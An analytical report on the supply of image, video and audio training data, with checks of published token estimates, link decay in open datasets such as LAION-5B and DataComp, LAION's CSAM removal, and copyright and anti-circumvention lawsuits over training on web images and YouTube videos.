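The usual total starts from round numbers, 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counts each image and each second of video as the same number of tokens. Standalone audio adds 50 to 100 trillion tokens. The last two columns below compare the result with the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. The delay is the extra time before developers run out of data, assuming that their datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, and that every token is as useful as a token of text.

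| Tokens per image or second | Images and video (trillion tokens) | With audio (trillion tokens) | Text and non-text together, as a multiple of text | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 90 to 140 | 1.2 | 2 to 3 months |
| 22 | 440 | 490 to 540 | 2.0 | 8 to 9 months |
| 290 | 5,800 | 5,850 to 5,900 | 12.5 | 2.5 years |

In the first row, the figure for images covers only the words they share with a caption, while the figure for audio covers the whole sound. This is why audio comes out larger than images and video combined. Counting only the words in the audio, at 2 to 3.3 tokens a second, would reduce its figure to between 1 and 3 trillion tokens.

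The total depends far more on the conversion rate than on the counts. Adding the lowest plausible image count, about 0.8 trillion, to YouTube's 9 trillion seconds gives roughly 10 trillion items. Adding the highest image count, 23 trillion, to a generous estimate of 31 trillion seconds for YouTube and five other platforms gives 54 trillion. The high total is 5.5 times the low one, while the highest conversion rate is 145 times the lowest.

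Access is the exception, at least for images. Few of the 10 trillion images seem to be on the open web, where the largest known collection has 100 billion. At 22 tokens per image, that collection comes to 2.2 trillion tokens, compared with 220 trillion for all 10 trillion images. Counting only that collection would cut the total for images and video by half, and nearly all of the remainder would be video.

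None of these totals includes a discount for quality. Keeping 11 to 30 per cent of the images would reduce their 220 trillion tokens to between 24 and 66 trillion. For video, Villalobos and colleagues guess that 10 to 50 per cent of hours contain usable pictures. Removing 30 per cent of those hours as duplicates, as NVIDIA did, leaves 15 to 77 trillion tokens. Images and video together then come to about 40 to 140 trillion tokens, and five passes over them would bring the effective stock to between 200 and 700 trillion.

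That range is similar to the effective stock of text, which Villalobos and colleagues put at 100 to 1,000 trillion. Images and video therefore roughly double the supply even after discounting, because repetition makes up for most of what filtering removes. Epoch AI makes the same adjustments for text in its 2024 report, and in the central estimate a fivefold penalty for quality exactly cancels the gain from five passes over the data. This balance is less certain for images, because researchers measured the 11 to 30 per cent on captioned web images, and a caption score can't be calculated for a phone snapshot that has no caption.

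### Checking the published totals

The 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues gives 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. Its image figure starts with the number of photographs people take each year, which the paper puts at "a couple trillion". At 30 tokens each, ten years of photographs would come to

2 trillion × 10 × 30 = 600 trillion tokens,

or twice the printed number. One trillion photographs a year would give 300 trillion. A footnote supports the lower figure, since it says that the average person takes about 100 pictures a year, which makes about 0.8 trillion for the whole world.

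Epoch AI's publications take different figures from the same Rise Above Research forecast: 50 to 200 billion images in the 2022 paper, a couple of trillion a year in the 2024 paper and about 1 trillion a year in the 2024 report. The forecast's title refers to "image capture", meaning photographs taken. Many of those stay on the phone, so ten years of captures is a poor estimate of how many images are online.

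The video figure has a larger error. Villalobos and colleagues start from 500 hours of uploads a minute, or 946 billion seconds a year, and assume ten years of uploads and 30 tokens a second. Those inputs give

946 billion × 10 × 30 ≈ 284 trillion tokens

for YouTube, but the paper says 100 trillion. It then divides by YouTube's 7 per cent share of web traffic to estimate all online video. With the stated inputs, the result is about 4,050 trillion tokens, three times the printed 1,350 trillion.

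A rate of 10 tokens a second gives almost exactly the printed number, since 946 billion × 10 × 10 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,351 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues may have changed the rate in either the text or the calculation but not both.

This matters because the paper argues that including video would change little, since about a quadrillion tokens of video is similar to the stock of text. Four quadrillion tokens would be eight times the indexed web and, at a growth rate of 2.7-fold a year, would delay a shortage by more than two years. But the larger figure is no more reliable than the smaller one, because both depend on the same traffic share. YouTube alone would add 284 trillion tokens, just over half the text supply.

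Epoch AI's 2024 report contradicts itself in a different way. Its summary says that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training, but its central figures only about double it, even with audio included. They give 440 trillion tokens for images and video, which the report rounds to 400 trillion, compared with about 500 trillion tokens of text.

The tripling seems to come from the claim that images and video "might each contribute as much as text". At 22 tokens, each contributes 220 trillion, less than half as much as text. The report also says that the extra data would allow training runs ten times larger. Computation grows with the square of the data, so tripling the data allows runs about nine times larger, but doubling it allows runs only four times larger.

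A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* suggested a tenfold increase. Reaching it with the same 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video would require about 225 tokens per image or second. That is ten times the central rate in the earlier report and close to the number of tokens OpenAI and Google billed for an image in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate could therefore have grown this much without anyone finding more images or video.

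Current commercial rates would push it higher still. Google's default of 1,120 tokens for an image and 95 for a second of video with sound gives

10 trillion × 1,120 + 10 trillion × 95 ≈ 12,150 trillion tokens,

or 24 times the text on the indexed web. Images make up 92 per cent of this, and most of them are out of a crawler's reach. With 100 billion images instead of 10 trillion, the total drops to about 1,060 trillion, twice the text.

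Developers could use this much non-text data only by changing the mix of data that models train on. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that images made up 10 to 40 per cent of the training data of models that handle both images and text. If the stock of non-text data were ten times the size of the text supply, a developer using both in proportion would need images, video and audio to make up about nine-tenths of the training data.

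### How the high estimate reaches 20 quadrillion

Epoch AI's 2024 report estimates that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens will be available by 2030, as an 80 per cent interval. It illustrates the upper end with a series of optimistic assumptions:

| Step | Running total (quadrillion tokens) |
|---|---|
| High estimate of text on the indexed web | 2 |
| Add 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each | 6 |
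| Double the stock by 2030 | 12 |
| Remove 80% as low quality | 2.4 |
| Train on the rest ten times | 24 |

The report rounds the result to about 20 quadrillion. Some of the steps have reasonable support. Removing 80 per cent is in line with practice for text, where filtering for FineWeb, a web dataset, discarded about 85 per cent of tokens, and it falls within DataComp's range for images. Ten passes worked for Wang and colleagues on the established tests. The doubling is harder to defend, because the same report expects text on the indexed web to grow by only 50 per cent by 2030.

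Images and video triple this number, but they are not the main reason it is so high. Without them, the same steps would still turn 2 quadrillion tokens of text into 8 quadrillion, 16 times the central estimate of the indexed web.

Taking the high end of every assumption usually gives a result far outside an 80 per cent interval, because all of them are unlikely to be high at once. Epoch AI's interval comes instead from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each quantity. When the simulation draws a large amount of text, it also tends to draw a large number of images, with a correlation of 0.7, and it links images to video in the same way. This makes extreme totals more common than if the quantities varied independently.

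Elsewhere, the report gives the interval as 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens. The training runs it says this data would support, from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations, show which version it probably used. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 0.3D², so

0.3 × (450 trillion)² ≈ 6 × 10²⁸

0.3 × (23 quadrillion)² ≈ 1.6 × 10³².

The second result rounds to 2 × 10³². With 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion, the results would round to 5 × 10²⁸ and 1 × 10³². The difference is negligible compared with the width of the interval, whose upper end is about 50 times its lower end.

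### When images were supposed to run out

In their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues also forecast when training datasets would grow as large as the whole stock of images. The abstract says between 2030 and 2060, while the list of main findings says between 2030 and 2070. The two methods behind these ranges gave different dates:

| Method | Central year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of image datasets | 2046 | 2037 to 2063 |
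| Growth in computing power | 2039 | 2032 to 2050 |

The first method extends the historical trend, in which the largest image datasets doubled every 41.5 months, or grew by about 22 per cent a year. The second assumes developers always use the best amount of data for their computing power, so dataset size grows with the square root of computing power. Villalobos and colleagues trusted this second method less for images than for text, because researchers knew less about how image models scale.

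The central date of 2046 doesn't follow from the growth rate in the paper. The largest dataset then had 3 billion images, the stock was 4.36 trillion and the stock was growing by 8 per cent a year. The time until the two meet is

ln(4,360 ÷ 3) ÷ ln(1.22 ÷ 1.08) ≈ 60 years,

which would be 2082. Even if people had stopped adding images in 2022, datasets growing by 22 per cent a year wouldn't have caught up until about 2059. To reach the stock by 2046 they would have to grow by at least 35 per cent a year. The paper mentions a few recent datasets far above the trend, and its simulation may have given weight to the faster growth they suggested.

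Villalobos and colleagues also counted every image as usable because, they wrote, they didn't know how to identify good image data. If only 11 to 30 per cent of images are worth keeping, the forecast's dates move 10 to 18 years earlier at the paper's growth rates. Reusing images can't offset this, because the forecast compares numbers of distinct images.

Datasets have since grown much faster than the trend. At the paper's growth rates of 18 to 31 per cent a year, the record would have risen from 3 billion images in 2022 to between 5 and 7 billion in 2025. WebLI-100B had 100 billion, so the record more than tripled each year on average. The starting figure was low, since Google had already collected 10 billion images for the first WebLI by 2022, but even growth from 10 to 100 billion in three years means the record more than doubled each year on average.

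This was a single jump rather than a steady trend, though. Wang and colleagues write that the largest reported datasets had levelled off at around 10 billion images before theirs. If datasets kept tripling from 2025, they would contain every image in the 2022 estimate before 2029, which is implausibly early. If growth returned to 22 per cent a year, it would take until about 2058. Developers also have less reason to keep growing their collections if the next 90 billion images barely improve scores on standard tests.

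Both dates are based on the assumption that developers can reach the trillions of pictures in private chats and behind logins. Developers may already be close to the limit for pictures on the open web. The rough estimate of distinct, usable images on the indexed web was 68 billion, fewer than Google has already collected.

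## Open image datasets that lose their images

A company with its own crawler can store every picture it downloads. Most other researchers depend on open datasets, and the largest of these contain no pictures. LAION-5B, for instance, is a list. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, each entry gives a picture's web address, caption, size and language, a score for how well the caption matches the picture, and the estimated chances that the picture has a watermark or is sexually explicit.

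Copyright is the usual reason that open image datasets provide links instead of the images themselves, according to the 2024 paper *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*. Linking to someone else's photograph carries less legal risk than distributing copies of it. Size is another reason. At an average of 50 kilobytes per picture, the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B would fill about 290 terabytes, while a list of links at 200 bytes each would take just over one terabyte.

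Every user therefore has to download the pictures again from the original sites, which pay for the traffic. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which describes a dataset of out-of-copyright images, points out that many of the hosts are public institutions. At 50 kilobytes a picture, ten research groups each downloading all of LAION-5B would transfer 2.9 million gigabytes in total from these sites.

Two users of an image dataset published as links are unlikely to end up with the same pictures. *Theia* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild part of Incidents1M, an older dataset of this kind. The team wanted exactly 100,000 images, so its program replaced each failed download with another link from the 1.7 million remaining. Anyone who repeats this later will also get 100,000 images, but some will be different.

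That makes experiments hard to repeat. The researchers who trained on DataComp obtained less than 90 per cent of its images, and their models came close to the published scores but did not match them. It is also harder to establish what a model has learned from. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) tests ways to tell whether a picture was in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION-5B. The tests need pictures that were definitely in the data, but the owner of a web address may have edited or deleted the picture there since.

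### How fast the links fail

Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that between 2 and 16 per cent of web links fail each year. Three tests of image datasets allow a comparison. The Stable Diffusion study found about 10 per cent of its LAION links dead. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* gives the loss of over 10 per cent for DataComp, and *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* has a larger test from April 2026. The yearly rates below come from

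yearly loss = 1 − (share still working)^(1 ÷ years).

| Links | Tested | Time since the links were known to work | Share lost | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Mid-2023 | 1.5 to 2 years | About 10% | 5 to 7% |
| DataComp | By September 2024 | Under 2 years | Over 10% | Over 5% |
| DataComp | April 2026 | Just over 3 years | 24% | About 8% |
| Image links in Common Crawl, 2014 to 2022 | Around the start of 2023 | Up to 9 years | 58% | At least 9% |

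The last row covers the first download by DataComp's organisers. Its rate is the least certain because nobody had checked those links before, so some may never have led to an image. The other rows start from links that had worked at least once.

In the 2026 test, the team had tried 372 million of a planned 941 million DataComp links. The server refused the request in 27 per cent of the failures, the file was missing in another 27 per cent, and the domain name no longer worked in 12 per cent. Ordinary visitors may still be able to see the refused images. Without the refusals, the loss would be 17 per cent, or about 6 per cent a year.

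Even a modest yearly rate removes a lot over time. Of 5 billion working links, the number left after five years would be

5 billion × 0.95⁵ ≈ 3.9 billion at a loss of 5 per cent a year

5 billion × 0.85⁵ ≈ 2.2 billion at a loss of 15 per cent a year.

At 8 per cent, the rate in the latest DataComp test, 3.3 billion would remain. By the same test, the about 29 billion captioned images that developers could have downloaded through Common Crawl around the start of 2023 would have shrunk to about 22 billion by April 2026, not counting new ones.

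Losses of this size would do little harm to most models if they were random, since DataComp found that training on a random part of its pool lowered scores only slightly. But when a website closes, all its pictures disappear together, and it may have held most of a dataset's photographs of one village or one craft.

### Pictures that change behind the link

When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can register it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Anyone who then downloads a dataset that links to those addresses gets the new pictures with the old captions. An attacker could use this to plant harmful or misleading training data.

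The standard protection is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from an image file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, so a user can recalculate it after downloading and discard images that don't match. LAION computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied this kind of attack.

A hash can't restore the original picture, and it rejects harmlessly altered images, such as a photograph the site has recompressed. LAION's hashes also wouldn't reveal a swap made between its first downloads in 2021 and early 2023.

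### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He used hashes to look for images that child-protection organisations already knew. He also searched for similar images and used classifiers to find unknown ones, which outside parties then checked. He found many hundreds of known images.

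According to LAION (2024), the report contained 1,008 working links, or about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It also complained that it had heard of the findings from the press the day before, although the Observatory had known of them for weeks or months.

LAION tried to filter out illegal material when it built the dataset. But 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that someone at LAION once told a researcher there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

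Between February and April 2024, LAION received lists of hashes from Thiel and from two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It compared them with the hashes it had computed in 2023, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. LAION found 2,861 matches, covering 2,236 different links. It also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing private information about children.

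LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of those links were probably dead. The limit applies only to material that the organisations had already catalogued, because a list of hashes can't identify an abusive image that nobody has reported. Thiel's search had turned up such images.

On 30 August 2024 LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, to researchers who state their affiliation and accept its conditions. Both of its versions are filtered using a score for how likely a picture is to be unsafe. One leaves out about 65 million pairs that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their text. The other uses a limit of 0.45 and leaves out about 176 million pairs.

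LAION writes that it chose a cutoff of 0.95 because no confirmed match scored lower. But its own timeline mentions 92 of Thiel's samples below that score, which only the hashes could have caught. Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original. Even the stricter filter accounts for little more than half of that difference, and the rest may be links that had stopped working before LAION computed its hashes.

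LAION couldn't recall the copies that people had already downloaded, but it offered a way to clean them. The owner of an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete every entry that the new list lacks. This removes tens of millions of mostly harmless entries along with the illegal ones, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse. A copy is cleaned only if its owner chooses to do this.

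Models are harder to clean, because deleting a link from a dataset doesn't undo what a model has learned from the picture. Thiel praised LAION's work but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In the same week, Runway removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It had stayed available for months after the report, and removing it didn't affect copies already on people's own computers.

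### Owners who say no

Some images become unavailable because their owners don't want them used for training. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid, though a crawler can ignore it. A server can also refuse requests that seem to come from a program, which may account for many of the refusals in the 2026 DataComp test. *Public Domain 12M* reports that Flickr has restricted automated access even to photographs under Creative Commons licences. It also cites a finding by the Data Provenance Initiative that owners had restricted up to 45 per cent of the content in major datasets.

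Opt-out registries let owners list the pictures or websites that they want developers to leave out. Developers can check their own lists against the registry before downloading. A registry helps only if developers consult it, and if it records web addresses, it misses copies of the same picture at other addresses.

Datasets that store their images need another way to honour later objections. When Public Domain 12M has to remove an image, its maintainers replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. This keeps the dataset the same size, but copies made before and after a replacement are not identical.

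### Kneschke v. LAION

A German lawsuit tests whether an objection in ordinary language is enough. The stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his photographs while it built its dataset. LAION had downloaded a preview of the photograph from a picture agency's website in the second half of 2021 to check the image against its caption. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

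German law allows copying for text and data mining, which means analysing works by computer to find information such as patterns and trends. It contains two relevant exceptions:

- Section 44b applies to anyone, including companies, but owners can opt out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable.
- Section 60d applies to non-commercial research organisations. It refers to the parts of section 44b that define and permit mining, but leaves out the part that lets owners opt out.

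Hamburg's regional court dismissed Kneschke's case against LAION on 27 September 2024, and the city's higher regional court rejected his appeal on 10 December 2025. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release, the appeal judges held that LAION had copied the photograph but that both exceptions applied. They found that Kneschke had not shown that a program could interpret the agency's terms in 2021. They also accepted LAION as a research organisation, even though companies can use its dataset. heise's *AI Training* reports that LAION owes Kneschke no payment under the ruling.

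A language model can now read a sentence banning bots, so the same wording might count as machine-readable for a download made today.

Kneschke then appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, describes the hearing. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy, leaving open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. The wording of section 44b favours LAION here, since it covers the analysis of "one or more" works.

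The December 2025 ruling is still the latest. The Federal Court plans to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). That decision may not settle the case. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) expected the judges to send questions about EU law to the European Court of Justice first.

That court is already considering a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. On 3 November, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised it that the case's questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing indicated that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still answered them. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thinks the EU exception behind section 44b usually covers training, but developers need lawful access to the material and can't take it from obvious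 pirate sites. The court often follows such advice but doesn't have to, and it may not rule on training at all if it agrees that the questions are hypothetical.

The outcome matters more to companies than to LAION, which could still win under the research exception even if the plain-language ban turns out to be valid. A company that downloaded the same photograph for a commercial model could not use that exception.

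### Whether to keep the lists up

LAION argues that open lists let anyone inspect the data and repeat experiments. The Stanford report supports the claim about inspection, since Thiel could search LAION-5B only because it was public. No outsider can run the same check on a company's private collection. The claim about repeating experiments is weaker. LAION describes Re-LAION-5B as a dataset for "fully reproducible" research, but if 6 to 8 per cent of links fail each year, some 15 to 20 per cent of its links would already have failed between late 2021 and its release.

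The strongest reason to take lists down is that they still link to pictures whose owners never agreed to their use, including private or illegal ones. Link rot gives those owners some control. If a parent deletes a family photograph from a blog, nobody who downloads the list afterwards will get it. An archive of image files removes that protection unless its maintainers handle deletion requests.

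Regular maintenance can find broken links in a dataset, but it can't bring back deleted images. *VisoGender* (2023), which describes a small test set for gender bias, promises a check for broken links every six months. That is practical for a set whose makers chose the links by hand.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that storing openly licensed images solves the problem of link decay. However, such images rarely have the captions needed to train an image generator. *MONET* combines openly licensed pictures with images from older link lists and distributes the files themselves. It includes 46.3 million images from LAION's English list and 18.5 million from COYO-700M, about 2 per cent of each. Because *MONET* includes only a selection of images from these lists, these shares don't measure how many links still work.

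Researchers who start late and have no crawler lose the most when the lists decay. A group that downloaded DataComp's pool in 2023 may still have nearly all 12.8 billion images. If the whole pool has decayed as much as the part tested in April 2026, a group starting that month could have downloaded about 9.7 billion. Large companies lose much less, because they can keep the images they have and crawl for more.

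## Who may train on YouTube

A crawler can save pictures from ordinary web pages, but most online video is on platforms that restrict downloading. The amount of video available for training depends heavily on which company is training the model. YouTube has about 2.5 billion hours of video, and anyone can watch the public videos for free. Its owner, Google, trains AI models on some of them, but other companies can't download them in bulk without breaking YouTube's terms. US courts are considering whether such downloading also breaks the law.

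### How YouTube limits copying

YouTube's terms of service forbid users to download, reproduce or distribute videos without permission. They also ban scrapers (programs that collect material automatically), except those of public search engines that follow YouTube's rules for crawlers. Paying subscribers can save videos to watch offline, but only in YouTube's app.

Technical barriers back up these rules. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Apple’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing by three YouTube creators, describes them. YouTube streams each video to its own player instead of offering the whole file. Before the stream starts, the viewer's browser has to supply credentials in the background to show that the request comes from an authorised player. YouTube also watches for unusual activity. If a visitor behaves like a program, YouTube can demand a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant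 to be easy for people and hard for machines, or cut off access.

The same defences hamper academics, who also use automated queries to sample YouTube. Stricter limits on scraping could therefore make it harder to estimate YouTube's size as well as to collect its videos.

### What Google may do with uploads

People who upload videos keep the copyright but give YouTube a worldwide, royalty-free licence. The licence lets YouTube copy the videos and make new works from them in connection with its business and that of its affiliates, which include Google.

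Google told The New York Times in April 2024 that it trained its models on some YouTube content, as its agreements with creators allowed. In June 2025 YouTube confirmed to CNBC that Google was using YouTube videos to train Gemini, its general-purpose model, and Veo 3, its video generator. YouTube said it used only some of its videos and honoured its agreements with creators and media companies, but it wouldn't say how many videos it used. Creators had no way to opt out of Google's own training.

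One per cent of YouTube would be 25 million hours of video, more than any collection that a rival has disclosed.

Creators can choose whether other companies may train on their videos, through a setting YouTube introduced in December 2024. They can allow all outside companies or only those they pick from a list, and the setting is off by default. If creators turned it on for 1 per cent of YouTube's hours, outside companies would have permission to train on the same 25 million hours. But YouTube said when it announced the setting that its ban on unauthorised scraping would still apply, so a company with a creator's consent also needs an approved way to get the video.

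### What other companies have collected

The best-known case is OpenAI's. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the company had used Whisper, its speech-recognition program, to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and had trained GPT-4 on the text. A million hours is only 0.04 per cent of YouTube.

Nvidia collected video on a larger scale for Cosmos, its family of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. In August 2024 the technology news site 404 Media published leaked messages about the project. In one, a manager described a plan to produce "a human lifetime" of visual experience every day as training data. Nvidia replied that its work complied with copyright law. If a lifetime means 80 years of viewing around the clock, the target was

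80 × 8,760 ≈ 700,000 hours a day.

People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Even at its target rate, Nvidia would not quite have kept up with new uploads. According to its 2025 paper on Cosmos, the company started with about 20 million hours of video, before heavy filtering. That equals about four weeks of YouTube uploads, but some of the video came from Nvidia's private sources and other websites.

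A month earlier, 404 Media had reported on a leaked spreadsheet indicating that Runway, which makes video generators, had trained on thousands of YouTube videos and on pirated films.

Other evidence comes from published datasets. In July 2024 the news organisation Proof News examined a file of subtitles, without pictures or sound, from 173,536 YouTube videos. Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and Salesforce had all used the file for training. In September 2025 Alex Reisner of The Atlantic reported finding links to more than 15.8 million YouTube videos in at least 13 video datasets used by AI developers. If those videos average 305 to 615 seconds, the two averages calculated earlier for all of YouTube, they total 1.3 to 2.7 million hours. Many of the datasets use only short clips, so developers probably trained on fewer hours.

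| Collection | Reported size | Share of YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles traced by Proof News | 173,536 videos | 0.001% of videos |
| Videos transcribed by OpenAI | Over 1 million hours | 0.04% of hours |
| Datasets traced by The Atlantic | 15.8 million videos | 0.1% of videos |
| Nvidia's raw video for Cosmos | 20 million hours | At most 0.8% of hours |

These figures are minimums, because they come from leaks, published datasets and a single technical paper. The largest speech collection any company has disclosed is Xiaomi's, with over 100 million hours of audio. If most of it came from YouTube, it would far exceed anything in the table.

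### A law against breaking digital locks

Many of the YouTube creators have sued under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that bans breaking digital locks, rather than over copying, as copyright owners usually do. By May 2026, more than twenty lawsuits had used section 1201 against automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data, according to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counts 138 copyright suits of all kinds against AI companies by the end of August.

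Section 1201(a) forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the law's definition, a measure controls access if people ordinarily need information or a process approved by the copyright owner to get past it and reach the work. Circumventing a measure includes unscrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding or disabling the measure, without the owner's authority.

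This gives creators two advantages over an ordinary copyright claim. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the right is independent of copyright infringement, so a creator there could win without proving that training a model on a video infringes copyright. Appeals courts disagree on this point, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) notes, and some require a link between the bypassing and an infringement. Nvidia has argued that such a suit undermines fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, according to Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation* (2025).

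The other advantage is money. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of how much the owner lost. If a court counted each downloaded video as one act, a million videos would cost

1 million × $200 = $200 million at the minimum

1 million × $2,500 = $2.5 billion at the maximum.

In an earlier suit, filed in August 2024, the YouTube creator David Millette accused Nvidia of unjust enrichment and unfair competition over Cosmos (Cole, 2024, *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation*). The newer suits focus instead on how Nvidia and others obtained the files.

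### Was the video ever locked?

Section 1201 bans trade in tools for breaking locks on access or locks on copying, but bans using such tools only against locks on access, according to Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026). If YouTube's measures only prevent copying, a company that got round them to train a model has not broken this law, although it may still have infringed copyright.

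Apple (2026) based its defence on that difference. Its motion to dismiss the creators' suit compares an access control to a black box that hides a painting until someone opens it, and a copy control to a glass case in a museum, where "you can look, but you cannot copy". Apple argued that the videos were like the painting in the glass case, because the creators had put them on a site that needs no password.

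Apple also argued that YouTube's measures don't "require" anything in their ordinary operation, because ordinary viewers never have to do anything to pass the checks. It further argued that circumvention means doing something to a lock, such as decrypting a file, and that a company that ignores a measure or complies with it has not circumvented it.

The creators relied on *Disney v. VidAngel*, a 2017 decision by the Ninth Circuit. VidAngel bought DVDs and decrypted them to make digital copies. Anyone who bought the DVDs could watch the films on an ordinary player, but the court still held that VidAngel had broken an access control. Ted Entertainment argues that, by the same reasoning, permission to watch a stream doesn't include permission to access the file behind it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the films on the DVDs were encrypted and Apple says the YouTube videos were not.

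Earlier cases could help the companies. In a 2004 case about printers, another appeals court reasoned that a technical measure doesn't control access to a work if people can reach the work another way, and compared this to locking a building's front door but leaving the back door open. The Ninth Circuit adopted the comparison in 2010, in a case about the game *World of Warcraft*. Chambers reports that the court treated the game's anti-cheating software as an effective control for material on the game company's servers, but not for parts of the game that players could reach without going through it.

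How the comparison applies to YouTube depends on the meaning of "access". If it means seeing and hearing a video, the website is an open door. If it means obtaining the video file, every route YouTube permits goes through its player. MLex's *YouTube creators oppose Snap motion to dismiss US copyright claims* (2026) reports that the creators argued for the second meaning in their case against Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat. That meaning fits the way YouTube delivers video, but it makes almost any restriction on downloading an access control, which would leave little for the separate rules on copy controls to cover.

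A request to stay out isn't enough to count as an access control. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had broken an access control by ignoring its robots.txt file, which he compared to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass (Stein 2025, *Opinion & Order*). A California court did accept a CAPTCHA as an access control in 2007, but Chambers points out that programs could not solve CAPTCHAs then and that AI agents increasingly can. Better AI may therefore weaken the protection CAPTCHAs give in the US, even as it strengthens the argument in Germany that a ban in plain language is machine-readable.

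### The 2026 rulings

The three creators who sued Apple are Ted Entertainment (which runs the h3h3 Productions channel), the golf instructor Matt Fisher and the company Golfholics. They have brought similar cases against several other companies. They want to represent all creators in the same position, which would greatly increase the possible damages.

Every company in the table below asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. A judge deciding such a request assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they would make a plausible case. If the judge denies the request, the creators still have to prove that the company took their videos and that YouTube's measures meet the law's definition.

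| Defendant | Court | Outcome or latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Snap | Central California | Dismissal refused, 19 August 2026 |
| ByteDance | Northern California | Dismissal refused, 2 October 2026 |
| Apple | Northern California | Dismissal refused, 9 October 2026 |
| Runway | New York | Dismissal refused, November 2026 |
| Amazon | Seattle | Second request to dismiss, 28 July 2026 |

The case against Snap concerns models that make videos from text or images, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). Ted Entertainment quotes parts of the order, in which Judge André Birotte rejected Snap's argument that YouTube's measures were only copy controls. He held that the creators had adequately alleged an access control because the measures let people reach the videos "only through the permitted channel", YouTube's streaming system. He also found nothing in the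 law requiring a barrier to be visible to users, which counters Apple's point about checks that run in the background.

MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, faces a claim over models such as MagicVideo. In its first request to dismiss, ByteDance (2026) argued that the creators had no standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of harm needed to sue. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley disagreed, finding it plausible that the creators had been harmed and that ByteDance had got round at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Her finding leaves room for ByteDance to win on other protections.

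A week later Judge Richard Seeborg let the creators' suit against Apple proceed, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). The glass-case argument did not end the suit, but Apple can raise it again once there is evidence about how YouTube's measures work. In November a New York judge also let a proposed class action against Runway proceed, finding the allegations sufficient at this stage, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

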